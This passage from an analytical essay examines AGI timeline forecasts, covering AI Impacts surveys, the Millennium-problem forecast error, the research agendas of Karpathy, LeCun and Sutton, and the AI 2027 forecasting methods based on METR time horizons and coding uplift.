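Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they point to differences in what respondents read first. Before giving a date for full automation, people had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Thinking about the hardest occupation to automate probably makes full automation look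 harder. If so, the later date reflects more thought about obstacles, though not necessarily better judgement.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, suspected that respondents had chosen not to think too hard. Together, the two dates would mean that for several generations machines could do everything better than people, including AI research, yet still could not do many jobs. That fits badly with another answer in the same survey. The median respondent gave about even odds that a common argument was broadly correct: once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years.

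For a third estimate, respondents judged how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. If someone has worked in an area for ten years and thinks it has covered a third of the distance, the rest would take 20 years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation. Only this estimate is based on progress respondents had observed, but it assumes a steady pace, and 60% of them said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

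In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, lists experts' "inconsistent and unreliable" predictions as the first of the surveys' serious limitations. She says researchers disagree so widely that individually they must be fairly inaccurate on average, though their combined judgement could still be good. The survey takes about 15 minutes, and most respondents probably settled on a date only when they read the question. Their answers still aren't random, since researchers from the four venues added in 2023 had similar opinions to those from the original two. The surveys seem to measure a shared impression of how far away AGI is, which researchers express as different numbers depending on the question.

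### Nearer milestones

AI Impacts also asks about nearer milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a song that could pass for a hit artist's work, and building a payment website from scratch. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year. In 2023, respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years.

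Forecasts for these tasks have moved in both directions. Of 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates by 2023, which suggests that the researchers of 2016 were too optimistic about them. Between 2022 and 2023, the average date for 32 tasks moved one year earlier, while the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. If respondents had based these longer-range forecasts on their task forecasts, the task dates would have had to move much more. A general change of mood after ChatGPT is a more likely explanation for the larger shifts.

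The clearest error so far concerns mathematics. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median respondent in December 2024 expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054, 29 years later. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000. In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In November, AI proved another, the Riemann hypothesis.

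Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a goal that needs an insight whose timing nobody can predict. They were right that experts couldn't predict it, but the insight came decades early, whereas people usually cite missing insights as a reason to expect delay.

Other well-informed people also failed to predict it. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours who had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, saw only a 7% chance of a Millennium problem being solved by the end of 2027. He had expected AI to do much worse on problems that require new ideas than on hard problems with known answers, where it was improving quickly. Opinion was already divided in 2025. Sarma and colleagues cite a panel in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%.

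The mathematics forecast also fits badly with the forecast for HLMI. The median researcher in 2023 expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2047, seven years before the date forecast in 2024 for solving a famous open problem. Both forecasts could be right, because a machine could outperform every mathematician and still fail at a problem that has defeated them all. But AI solved such problems in 2026 while still doing many ordinary jobs worse than people. Researchers apparently expected AI to acquire abilities in roughly the order that people find them difficult.

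Subtracting 28 years from the HLMI date as well would be wrong. A computer can check a proof, which helps developers train AI on mathematics, but HLMI also includes wiring a house and performing surgery. The error is strong evidence that researchers' forecasts for a demanding intellectual task can be decades too late, and weaker evidence that their other forecasts are too late.

### Who answers

In 2023, about 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted didn't take part in its survey. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) doubted the results because researchers unconcerned about AI risks might not have opened the survey. AI Impacts had tried to prevent this by describing the topic only as the future of AI progress in its invitation to about 20,000 people, and by offering them $50 each. Among those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. A 2025 survey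 by another team received about 50% more replies, but its response rate was only 4%.

The known differences between people who replied and people who didn't are modest. Women responded at about two thirds of the overall rate, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers contacted. People whose first degree was from Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate, and they expected HLMI significantly sooner than people who had studied in North America. According to AI Impacts, a survey without this imbalance would have given a slightly earlier date. The usual suspicion is that enthusiasts are overrepresented, which would bias the date in the other direction. The results could still be biased if people declined because of their opinions, which demographic records can't reveal.

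The choice of population probably matters more than who responds within it. Müller and Bostrom report that 123 people at a 2006 conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty said in more than 50 years and another fifty said never. Only six years later, respondents to Müller and Bostrom's own survey gave a median date 28 years away for a less demanding goal. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026) reported that 91% of staff at Anthropic expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. Some of this second gap may reflect differences between the jobs, since Anthropic employs many programmers.

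AI Impacts' respondents, who fall outside both of those groups, have published research on AI, but many work on narrow problems and have thought little about AGI. Asked how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, only 10.3% called the subject a particular interest. This reduces the risk that enthusiasts dominate the results, but it also means most of the dates come from people who have not studied the question closely.

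### Doubts about scaling

In a survey published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Cotra, by contrast, had estimated only a 10% chance that transformative AI would need more computation than any of her six anchors suggested.

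The two figures are only partly in conflict, because Cotra allowed for much more computation than anyone could afford at the time, and her target was an effect on the world rather than a match for human abilities. The phrase "current approaches" is also vague. Training models to reason at length before they answer could count as a new approach or as a further use of an old one, so two researchers who agree about the technology could answer the survey question differently. AAAI's members include specialists in logic, planning and other traditions that compete with neural networks, who may see weaknesses that others overlook or have a professional reason to hope that scaling fails.

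If the 76% are right, scaling fails the second test of a roadmap, because someone could complete every step and still not have AGI. That doesn't give us a better plan, since people can agree that something is missing without agreeing on what it is. There isn't one in the AI Impacts surveys either, though their list of 39 tasks comes closest because outsiders can check its dates. The tasks are only samples of what people can do, and an AI that completed all 39 would still be far from doing every task better than people.

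Doubt about scaling is compatible with an early date. Suppose a researcher gives scaling a 20% chance of producing AGI by 2040. If it doesn't, she thinks there is a 40% chance that someone will find what is missing and build AGI by the same year. Her total is:

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.52, or 52%

She can therefore call scaling unlikely to work and still expect AGI within 14 years. But about three fifths of her 52% depends on a discovery she may be unable to describe. If a survey records only her date, readers cannot check whether that discovery is getting closer.

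## Researchers who name the missing pieces: Karpathy, Hassabis, LeCun and Sutton

Some researchers have published a forecast of roughly five to twenty years for AGI and a list of what today's AI still lacks, whereas survey respondents give a date without describing the discovery it may depend on. The researchers' lists overlap, and most include continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training has ended. But the researchers disagree about how to supply the missing abilities, and none of them derives the forecast from the list.

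### Karpathy's decade

In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *AGI is still a decade away*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, predicted a "decade of agents" while others in the industry were announcing a year of agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own. Karpathy meant one that an employer could hire like an intern, and he thought making such agents work would take about ten years, until around 2035. In a blog post about the interview, also titled *AGI is still a decade away*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that he defined an agent differently. By his own definition, he had accepted 2025 as the year of agents the day before the post. Fortune (2025) reported the forecast as "at least a decade", which turned Karpathy's central estimate into a minimum.

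Karpathy said the agents of 2025 lacked intelligence, couldn't handle enough kinds of input, were poor at operating a computer and didn't remember what people told them. Patel illustrated the memory problem with Meta's language model Llama 3. In training, the model keeps about 0.07 bits per token (a word or part of a word). During a conversation it stores 320 kilobytes per token, about 35 million times as much, but only until the conversation ends. Karpathy compared what the model keeps from training to a hazy recollection and the conversation to working memory. People seem to transfer some of the day's experience into lasting memory while they sleep, and he said language models had no equivalent.

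Patel then asked why this should take ten years, when he himself couldn't tell whether continual learning was a 5-year problem or a 50-year one. Karpathy answered that he had spent about 15 years in AI watching how predictions turned out. He thought the problems were difficult but solvable, and when he averaged it all out, "it just feels like a decade to me". Karpathy was unusually candid about how he arrived at his date, but it rests on his judgement alone, and AI researchers get little feedback on forecasts this long.

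Karpathy also had a specific reason for expecting slower progress than some of his colleagues did. He had just written nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that build a small version of ChatGPT, and coding agents had helped little because they kept steering him towards standard solutions. He concluded that models were "not very good at code that has never been written before". AI research consists largely of writing such code, so he doubted that AI would soon speed up its own development, as *AI 2027* depicts. Later results have seriously weakened this argument. Within thirteen months, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which it could not have copied from anyone, and METR was reporting rapid improvement in the skills that matter for AI research. Neither result shows that a model can remember last month's work, so the rest of his list is less affected.

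### Hassabis's breakthroughs and Ramsundar's five properties

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has often forecast AGI in five to ten years and said that it may need one or two more breakthroughs. The gaps he names include continual learning and long-term planning. His range varies with the occasion. *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, an October 2025 overview by Hastings-Woodhouse, put Hassabis's forecast at three to five years. Counted from 2025, the two ranges together span 2028 to 2035.

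To turn the number of breakthroughs AGI needs into a date, we need to know how often they come. In about 15 years in the field, Karpathy counts two or three shifts after which "the entire field has suddenly looked a different way", or roughly one every five to eight years. If AGI needs one more, that pace would put it five to eight years away, which fits the later part of Hassabis's range. Two more would take 10 to 15 years. But the next shift may not supply what AGI needs, since Karpathy regards one of his own examples, the years when many researchers trained AI to play video games, as a misstep.

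In Deep Forest's *15 Years to AGI?*, Bharath Ramsundar, whose company uses AI in chemistry, tries to name the missing pieces more systematically. The essay is undated but links to a web page from 19 January 2026, so he finished it on or after that date. A 15-to-20-year horizon from 2026 ends between 2041 and 2046. Ramsundar was sceptical about AGI until growth in computing power, the number of talented people entering the field and progress in coding tools changed his mind. He lists five properties that AI still lacks.

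| Property | What AI should be able to do | How it might get there |
|---|---|---|
| Robust common sense | Avoid routine mistakes that a ten-year-old would find silly | Huge amounts of data and simulation, or new ideas |
| Intuitive physics | Handle objects and find its way around new rooms as well as a five-year-old | Training in realistic game worlds, which need better physics simulation |
| Embodiment | Act in the physical world without endangering people | Better robot hardware, stability and control |
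| Long-term planning | Make and carry out plans that last years | New algorithms, or perhaps only larger models |
| Continual learning | Learn new things without losing old ones | New ideas |

Ramsundar's evidence comes from his own company, which had to build extensive checks to stop language models from inventing carbon atoms in chemical reactions, although any high-school student knows that atoms can't come from nowhere.

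Ramsundar puts the chance that 15 years of well-funded research will be enough at slightly better than even, then adds, "honestly, who knows!" Those odds are harder to justify than they look, because if AGI needs all five properties and progress on each is independent, each needs about an 87% chance to give even odds overall (0.87 to the fifth power is 0.50). Yet he sees a reasonable chance that continual learning will still be a problem in more than 15 years. If that lowers its chance to 70%, each of the other four needs about 92%. He also warns that the list may be incomplete, but he concedes that many people would accept an AGI without a body. Dropping embodiment would bring his date closer to Karpathy's, since an office intern needs no robot hardware.

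### LeCun's design for a machine that plans

In June 2022, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a complete design with six modules in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022). He asks how a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours when self-driving systems need far more practice. He answers that people already have a world model, an internal picture of how things behave, and can foresee that a car will skid if it takes a bend too fast.

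| Module | What it does | How it gets its abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world from sensors | Learns to summarise what it observes |
| World model | Fills in what the sensors miss and predicts the results of actions | Learns by predicting, largely from video |
| Cost | Scores how bad a state is for the machine | Designers fix part of it; a "critic" learns to predict future scores |
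| Short-term memory | Stores states and their costs | LeCun leaves the details open |
| Actor | Proposes actions and carries them out | Searches for the best plan, then learns to act without searching |
| Configurator | Divides a task into subgoals and adjusts the other modules | LeCun leaves this open |

To plan, the actor proposes a series of actions. The world model predicts the state after each one, and the cost module adds up the scores:

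next state = Pred(current state, action)

total cost = C(state 1) + C(state 2) + ... + C(state T)

Suppose a car is approaching a bend. Keeping its speed might bring penalties of 0 now, 0 a second later and 9 when it skids, for a total of 9. Braking might bring penalties of 1, 1 and 0, for a total of 2, so the actor chooses to brake. Every module is a smooth mathematical function, so the actor can calculate how a small change to each action would change the total, and improve the plan step by step without trying every possible action. It carries out only the first action or two before observing the world again and replanning.

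Control engineers have planned this way for decades, but in LeCun's design the machine learns its world model and part of its cost function. Planning takes a lot of computation, and the machine can plan only one task at a time, so a faster part of the actor learns to imitate the plans. Similarly, a learner driver thinks about every gear change at first and later changes gear without thinking.

The world model is the hardest part to train. A system can learn from video by trying to predict the next few seconds, but the future is uncertain. If a car comes to a fork, it may go left or right, and a system that has to produce one picture will average the two into a blur. LeCun's solution, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts summaries instead of pictures. One network summarises the present clip, another summarises the next, and a predictor tries to predict the second summary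 from the first. The summaries can leave out details that nobody could predict. An extra variable stands for whatever the present doesn't reveal, such as which way the car will turn.

This can lead to what LeCun calls collapse, where both networks give every clip the same summary, so the predictions are always correct but useless. One remedy is to train the system to reject false pairs of clips, but the number of false pairs it needs may grow exponentially with the complexity of the summaries. LeCun prefers to train the networks to keep as much information as possible while still making the next summary predictable. He would then stack several of these systems, with the lower ones predicting fractions of a second and the higher ones predicting longer periods in less detail.

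Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, explain why a system should learn mostly by prediction. Prediction gives it millions of bits of information per example, compared with 10 to 10,000 bits from a human label and a few bits from a reward. Karpathy also criticizes training by reward, in which a model may work on a mathematics problem for a minute and receive a single number at the end. He compares this to "sucking supervision through a straw".

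LeCun gave no dates, but he expected the work to take "many years" and called the world model one of the main obstacles to real progress "over the next decades". He acknowledged that nobody knew whether the stacked version could learn from video. He called the configurator the "most mysterious" part because he couldn't explain how it would learn to break a task into subgoals, which is much of what people mean by long-term planning.

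Researchers have since built parts of the design. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, learned to predict from video and could then plan simple movements for a robot arm, but it lacked the full stack of time scales. LeCun left Meta in late 2025, and his company AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In late May 2026, papers from his circle supported the way JEPA systems are trained but showed that current models are brittle. In July, LeCun was still calling language models a dead end, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).

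Language models have since acquired some of the abilities LeCun said they lacked. Dawid and LeCun wrote that the systems of 2023 "cannot reason or plan", partly because most of them performed a fixed number of calculations between question and answer. Models trained to reason at length before answering have overcome that limit without a JEPA or a cost module. LeCun, who has a billion-dollar financial interest in being right, now has his strongest case in the physical world, which is hard to learn about from text and where robots still lag far behind people.

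### The twelve steps of the Alberta Plan

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), published a research plan with two colleagues in August 2022. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) describes an agent that receives an observation and a reward at every moment and responds with an action, aiming for the largest total reward over time. Like LeCun's machine, it has perception, a way of choosing actions, a way of judging situations and a model of the world. But it learns from its own experience, without special training data, and it learns continually as it runs rather than in a separate training period.

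| Step | Goal |
|---|---|
| 1. Representation I | Keep learning from a stream of examples, using a fixed set of features (the aspects of the data it pays attention to) |
| 2. Representation II | Create new features and discard poor ones |
| 3. Prediction I | Predict many signals over time, as they arrive |
| 4. Control I | Choose actions as well as make predictions |
| 5. Prediction II | Predict average reward in tasks that never end |
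| 6. Control II | Develop never-ending problems for testing the agent |
| 7. Planning I | Plan for the highest average reward |
| 8. Prototype-AI I | Combine these abilities in an agent that models the world one moment ahead |
| 9. Planning II | Decide which possibilities are worth thinking about |
| 10. Prototype-AI II | Set itself subtasks and plan with their solutions |
| 11. Prototype-AI III (Oak) | Keep judging which features, subtasks and models are useful, and replace the rest |
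| 12. Prototype-IA | Make a person or another agent more capable |

The early steps are quite precise. In step 1, the agent makes a prediction, finds out how wrong it was and adjusts the weight it gives to each feature:

new weight = old weight + step size × error × feature

Most methods use one step size for all the weights, and an expert chooses it. In the Alberta Plan, the agent learns a separate step size for each weight. An agent predicting traffic delays might learn to adjust the weight for rain quickly and the weight for the colour of passing cars hardly at all. This should also help with catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network overwrites old knowledge as it learns. If most weights have tiny step sizes, learning something new changes only the few that matter.

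Step 10 adds planning on a larger scale. Suppose a robot has a feature whose value is high when it stands next to a door. The robot sets itself the subtask of reaching a door, learns how to do it and what usually follows, and can then treat "go to the door" as a single move in a longer plan. By repeating this process many times, an agent might progress from moving its wheels to planning a journey. The last steps are less definite, and Sutton and colleagues expect them to change a lot as researchers get closer.

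The document sets out a plan "for the next 5–10 years", which would end between 2027 and 2032. Its twelve steps have no individual dates.

Sutton has changed institutions several times since then. DeepMind closed its Alberta office, and Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023) reported that he would set up a non-profit to carry out the plan. He then joined Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's AI company. Amii, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, said the two were focused on a "genuine AI prototype by 2030". This deadline is clearer than any in the plan, though nobody has defined what would count as a genuine prototype. In 2026 Sutton left Keen with Khurram Javed, a former student, to found Oak Lab, named after the design in step 11. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, the lab's ultimate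 goal is an agent with a trillion adjustable parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

In an interview published as Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton said that step 2, which he now describes as continual deep learning, was almost the most important because it "unlocks everything else". He and his colleagues have published a partial solution, continual backprop, which keeps adding fresh random units to a neural network so that it doesn't lose its ability to learn. He hopes to have a much better method in "the next couple years". The plan was meant to take five to ten years, and after four its second step is still unsolved. Researchers can work on several steps at once, so this doesn't mean that only a sixth of the work is done. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes a later version of step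 11. According to galtay's notes on a 2025 talk, Sutton has put checkmarks beside the parts of that design to show how far he thinks each has progressed.

Javed thinks 20 watts could be possible in five to ten years. Sutton supports this with Moore's Law. If computing power per watt doubles every 18 months, a job that takes 2,000 watts today will take 20 watts in ten years. The arithmetic is right for ten years (6.7 doublings, or a factor of about 100), but five years brings only a tenfold improvement, which leaves the agent at 200 watts. The calculation also assumes that someone could build the agent on 2,000 watts today, so it doesn't include the time needed to discover how to build it. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton believes that deep learning needs "fundamentally new ideas".

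Sutton puts the skilful use of language at "20 percent or a quarter" of intelligence. He has also argued that generative AI is incapable of real discovery because it can't evaluate its own output, but the mathematical proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against that. His narrower argument about learning in the physical world holds up better. A program for mathematics or board games starts with rules that define the allowed moves, whereas an agent in the physical world must first learn what its actions do. Sutton sees no convincing example of AI that learns a model of those effects for itself and then plans with it.

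### The missing pieces as roadmaps

| Test of a roadmap | Karpathy and Hassabis | Ramsundar | LeCun | Alberta Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names its steps | Abilities only | Abilities, with possible routes | Components, with some steps | Yes |
| The steps would suffice | Not claimed | Probably not | Unknown | Unknown |
| A known way to take each step | No | No | For some | For some |
| Outsiders can check progress against dates | Only the final date | Barely | No | Only the overall period |

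The Alberta Plan comes closest to a roadmap, and Sutton and his colleagues explain its weaknesses themselves. They describe a dilemma of "the parts and the whole". Nobody can build a complete AI system without good methods for its core abilities, but nobody can be sure which abilities are essential until a complete system exists. Even a careful plan therefore cannot show in advance that its steps are enough. Sutton and his colleagues respond by working on the parts and the whole at once, and they expect to waste some effort.

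Ramsundar expects to know within a couple of years whether world models are the right way to give AI common sense. That expectation is vague, but readers can check it in 2028, sooner than the other predictions here and long before his date for AGI.

The researchers also disagree about where to start. At OpenAI, Karpathy worked on an agent meant to learn to use web pages by clicking and typing, but it earned rewards so rarely that it learned almost nothing. He now thinks an agent must be built on a language model. Sutton thinks that relying on human text eventually holds a system back, and LeCun wants to begin with video. Karpathy also doubts Sutton's comparison with animals, because a zebra that can run within minutes of birth inherits most of that ability through evolution, whereas Sutton's agent would have to learn nearly everything itself. At most one of these researchers can be right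 about the best starting point, so experts who agree that AI lacks continual learning may still be relying on different discoveries.

### Why complete roadmaps are rare

Researchers can schedule experiments on continual learning, but they can't schedule its solution the way a construction company schedules a bridge. The company has built other bridges and knows how long each stage takes. A researcher who could schedule the solution that precisely would already know most of it. John McCarthy made this objection to Japan's Fifth Generation project in 1983, and it applies equally to step 2 of the Alberta Plan.

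A detailed schedule could even do harm. In about 2016, many leading researchers thought that training agents on games was the way to general intelligence. A roadmap from that time would probably have listed harder and harder games and left out large language models, which Karpathy now considers a precondition for useful agents.

AGI is also too loosely defined for anyone to plan backwards from it. In July 2026 Alexandre Lebrun, the chief executive of LeCun's company, said he opposed using the term at all, according to 蕃新聞's *AI 術語定義掀論戰 AMI Labs 執行長籲捨「AGI」炒作* (2026). An anonymous researcher quoted in the same article said that some people picture human-level performance, others picture consciousness, and venture capitalists picture whatever would raise a company's value to $10 billion. The definition affects what a plan must include, since Ramsundar's AGI requires robotics, which a plan for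 an office assistant can leave out.

Companies have another reason to publish little. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has claimed that his company "knows how to build AGI", as Hastings-Woodhouse notes. If so, publishing the method would help its competitors. Outsiders can't tell a secret plan from a confident guess, so the claim should carry little weight until results confirm it. Secrecy also makes the published plans a skewed sample, since LeCun and Sutton both reject the approach that the leading companies follow, while those companies may have detailed internal plans for the next few years.

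### From a few hard problems to ten years

Karpathy expects AGI to take about a decade because a handful of difficult but solvable problems remain. Suppose that AGI arrives when the last of these problems is solved, that each has an even chance of being solved within ten years, that its chance of being solved in any one year stays constant, and that progress on one doesn't affect the others.

| Problems on the list | Chance that all are solved in ten years | Median time to solve all of them |
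|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 years |
| 2 | 25% | 18 years |
| 4 | 6% | 27 years |

A forecaster who feels that each problem alone will take about a decade should therefore expect the whole list to take much longer. Karpathy's ten years may already cover the whole list. If so, his estimate implies that he expects most of the problems to be solved well before 2035, and it would help to know which ones and when.

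The table also assumes the list is complete. Some problems appear only after researchers have solved earlier ones, as LeCun found when predicting summaries instead of pictures led to collapse. If researchers solved four known problems one after another, at two and a half years each, they would finish in ten years. If every solution also had an even chance of exposing another problem that took just as long, the expected number of problems would double to eight and the expected time to 20 years.

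Other considerations shorten the estimate. The problems may be related, so one discovery could solve several. Patel suggested that continual learning might emerge on its own if developers rewarded a model for performance across many sessions, much as the ability to learn within a conversation emerged from training on text, but Karpathy was not convinced. Developers may also find a route that makes an item on the list unnecessary, as they did when language models learned to reason without LeCun's planning modules. And if AI takes over much of AI research, the yearly chance of solving each problem will rise, which the table doesn't allow for.

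These adjustments can turn the same list into a forecast of five years or thirty. Progress on the list is still worth watching, but solving one problem should usually move the date less than people expect. With four independent problems, solving one today cuts the median wait from 27 years to 23. If the solution exposes another problem just as hard, the wait stays at 27.

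## AI 2027 and its authors' revised forecasts

A list of unsolved problems is a poorer guide to the date of AGI if AI takes over solving them. The path to AGI in *AI 2027* depends entirely on that possibility. In the scenario, a fictional company automates coding, then AI research, and then uses its automated researchers to build AI that surpasses people at everything. It is the most explicit public path to AGI, and OpenAI has since made an automated AI researcher one of its targets. The scenario's authors moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. By November 2026 they again expected AI research to be automated in 2027.

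### How the scenario was written

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote the *AI 2027* scenario one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025 and repeatedly asking what would follow until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. The scenario first ended in disaster, so they added a more hopeful ending that starts from roughly the same premises.

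Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had published an earlier scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He got many things wrong but correctly predicted export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million.

In AI 2027, AI automates coding first, because AI was already improving quickly at coding and AI research involves a lot of it. Next, AI automates what the authors call research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Better AI then does better research, which produces better AI. The authors now track this path with three milestones.

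| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

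The authors define AGI as the third milestone. This definition is stricter than many because it compares AI with the best experts rather than typical workers.

Many readers took the title "AI 2027" as the authors' central estimate. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster might, for example, give AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but the running total doesn't pass 50% until 2029, which is her median. When the scenario came out, Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had a median of 2031 for AGI, four years after the year in the title.

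### Turning a time horizon into a date

In December 2025 the authors' organisation, the AI Futures Project, released a new forecasting model. It projects effective compute and estimates how much an Automated Coder would need, to predict the year one will arrive. In the model, automated coding and improving research taste speed up the growth of effective compute from that year on.

The difficult part is the amount needed for an Automated Coder. At first the authors estimated it from METR's time horizons. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, which is 74 times as long:

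log₂(2,000 ÷ 27) = 6.2 doublings

At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take 22 months, so AI would reach a time horizon of one working year in October 2028. At seven months per doubling, the average for 2019 to 2025, it would take 43 months, until July 2030. The table repeats the calculation for a shorter and a longer target.

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 27 hours | Date if doubling takes 3.6 months | Date if doubling takes 7 months |
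|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (170 hours) | 2.7 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.5 | September 2029 | June 2032 |

METR's measurements are less reliable for long tasks. In the task set described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler tested the effect of such uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current pace.

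A single measurement can easily mislead a forecaster. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 soon scored about 12 hours, and she decided her guess was much too cautious, though Planned Obsolescence gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for that score. November's figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, although it comes from a different set of tasks.

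### Which horizon means full automation?

The table's rows differ by years, and nobody knows which row is right. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the result. Much of an engineer's year at a company consists of shorter jobs rather than one 2,000-hour task of that kind, which suggests that a horizon of weeks might be enough. But the engineer also remembers decisions from months earlier and notices when the goal has changed, which self-contained tasks barely test.

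Forecasters' guesses about the time horizon needed have varied. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought in 2025 that automation might start to speed up AI research substantially once AI could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put that about four years away. If METR is right about Anthropic, a substantial speed-up came much sooner, when the best public models could still only do 27-hour tasks with 50% reliability. Kokotajlo at first thought an Automated Coder would need to do three-year tasks with 80% reliability, and later cut this to one-year tasks.

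In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubt whether any finite horizon corresponds to full automation of coding. A person who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one, so an AI with the same general skills might have no upper limit on the length of project it could handle. In that case, each doubling of the horizon should take less time than the last. If each took 10% less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months, AI would reach a working year in 17 months instead of the 22 needed at a constant rate, and every possible length within 36 months (3.6 ÷ 0.1). Forecasters disagree about whether the trend will accelerate in this way, and the data so far can't settle it.

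### Measuring how much AI speeds up engineers

Because of these problems, Lifland and his co-authors added two other methods in August 2026. Their favourite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the quantity they extend is uplift minus one:

months needed = doubling time × log₂((uplift at full automation − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

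Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 today, 20 at full automation and a doubling time of five months. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, which put the Automated Coder in May 2028.

This method makes the end point clearer but the starting point less certain. A METR study published in February 2026 measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an April survey, though people tend to overestimate their own speed-up. With the other inputs unchanged, the formula gives May 2029 for a starting uplift of 1.2 and September 2027 for 4.

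The third method extends the trend in AI companies' fast-growing revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, had grown tenfold each year. Lifland and colleagues found it somewhat encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. The agreement would be more impressive if different people had chosen each method's inputs without seeing the other results.

The published dates also reflect a good deal of judgement. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) states that its authors' overall views are only partly based on their modelling, and argues that every forecaster needs intuition. Each author decides how much weight to give each method, so one model can produce quite different forecasts. In August, Lifland put his median for the Automated Coder more than two years later than Kokotajlo's and gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

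### How the 2025 predictions fared

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put AI progress at 65% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. It covers only the scenario's numerical predictions, which had mixed results. Most of the scenario's descriptions, such as AI agents that impress people but often bungle their tasks, were on schedule.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
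|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| AI's speed-up of AI research | – | Behind schedule |

The speed-up was behind the forecast mainly because the authors had overestimated its starting level. By the end of 2025, it had only reached about the level they had assumed for the beginning of the scenario.

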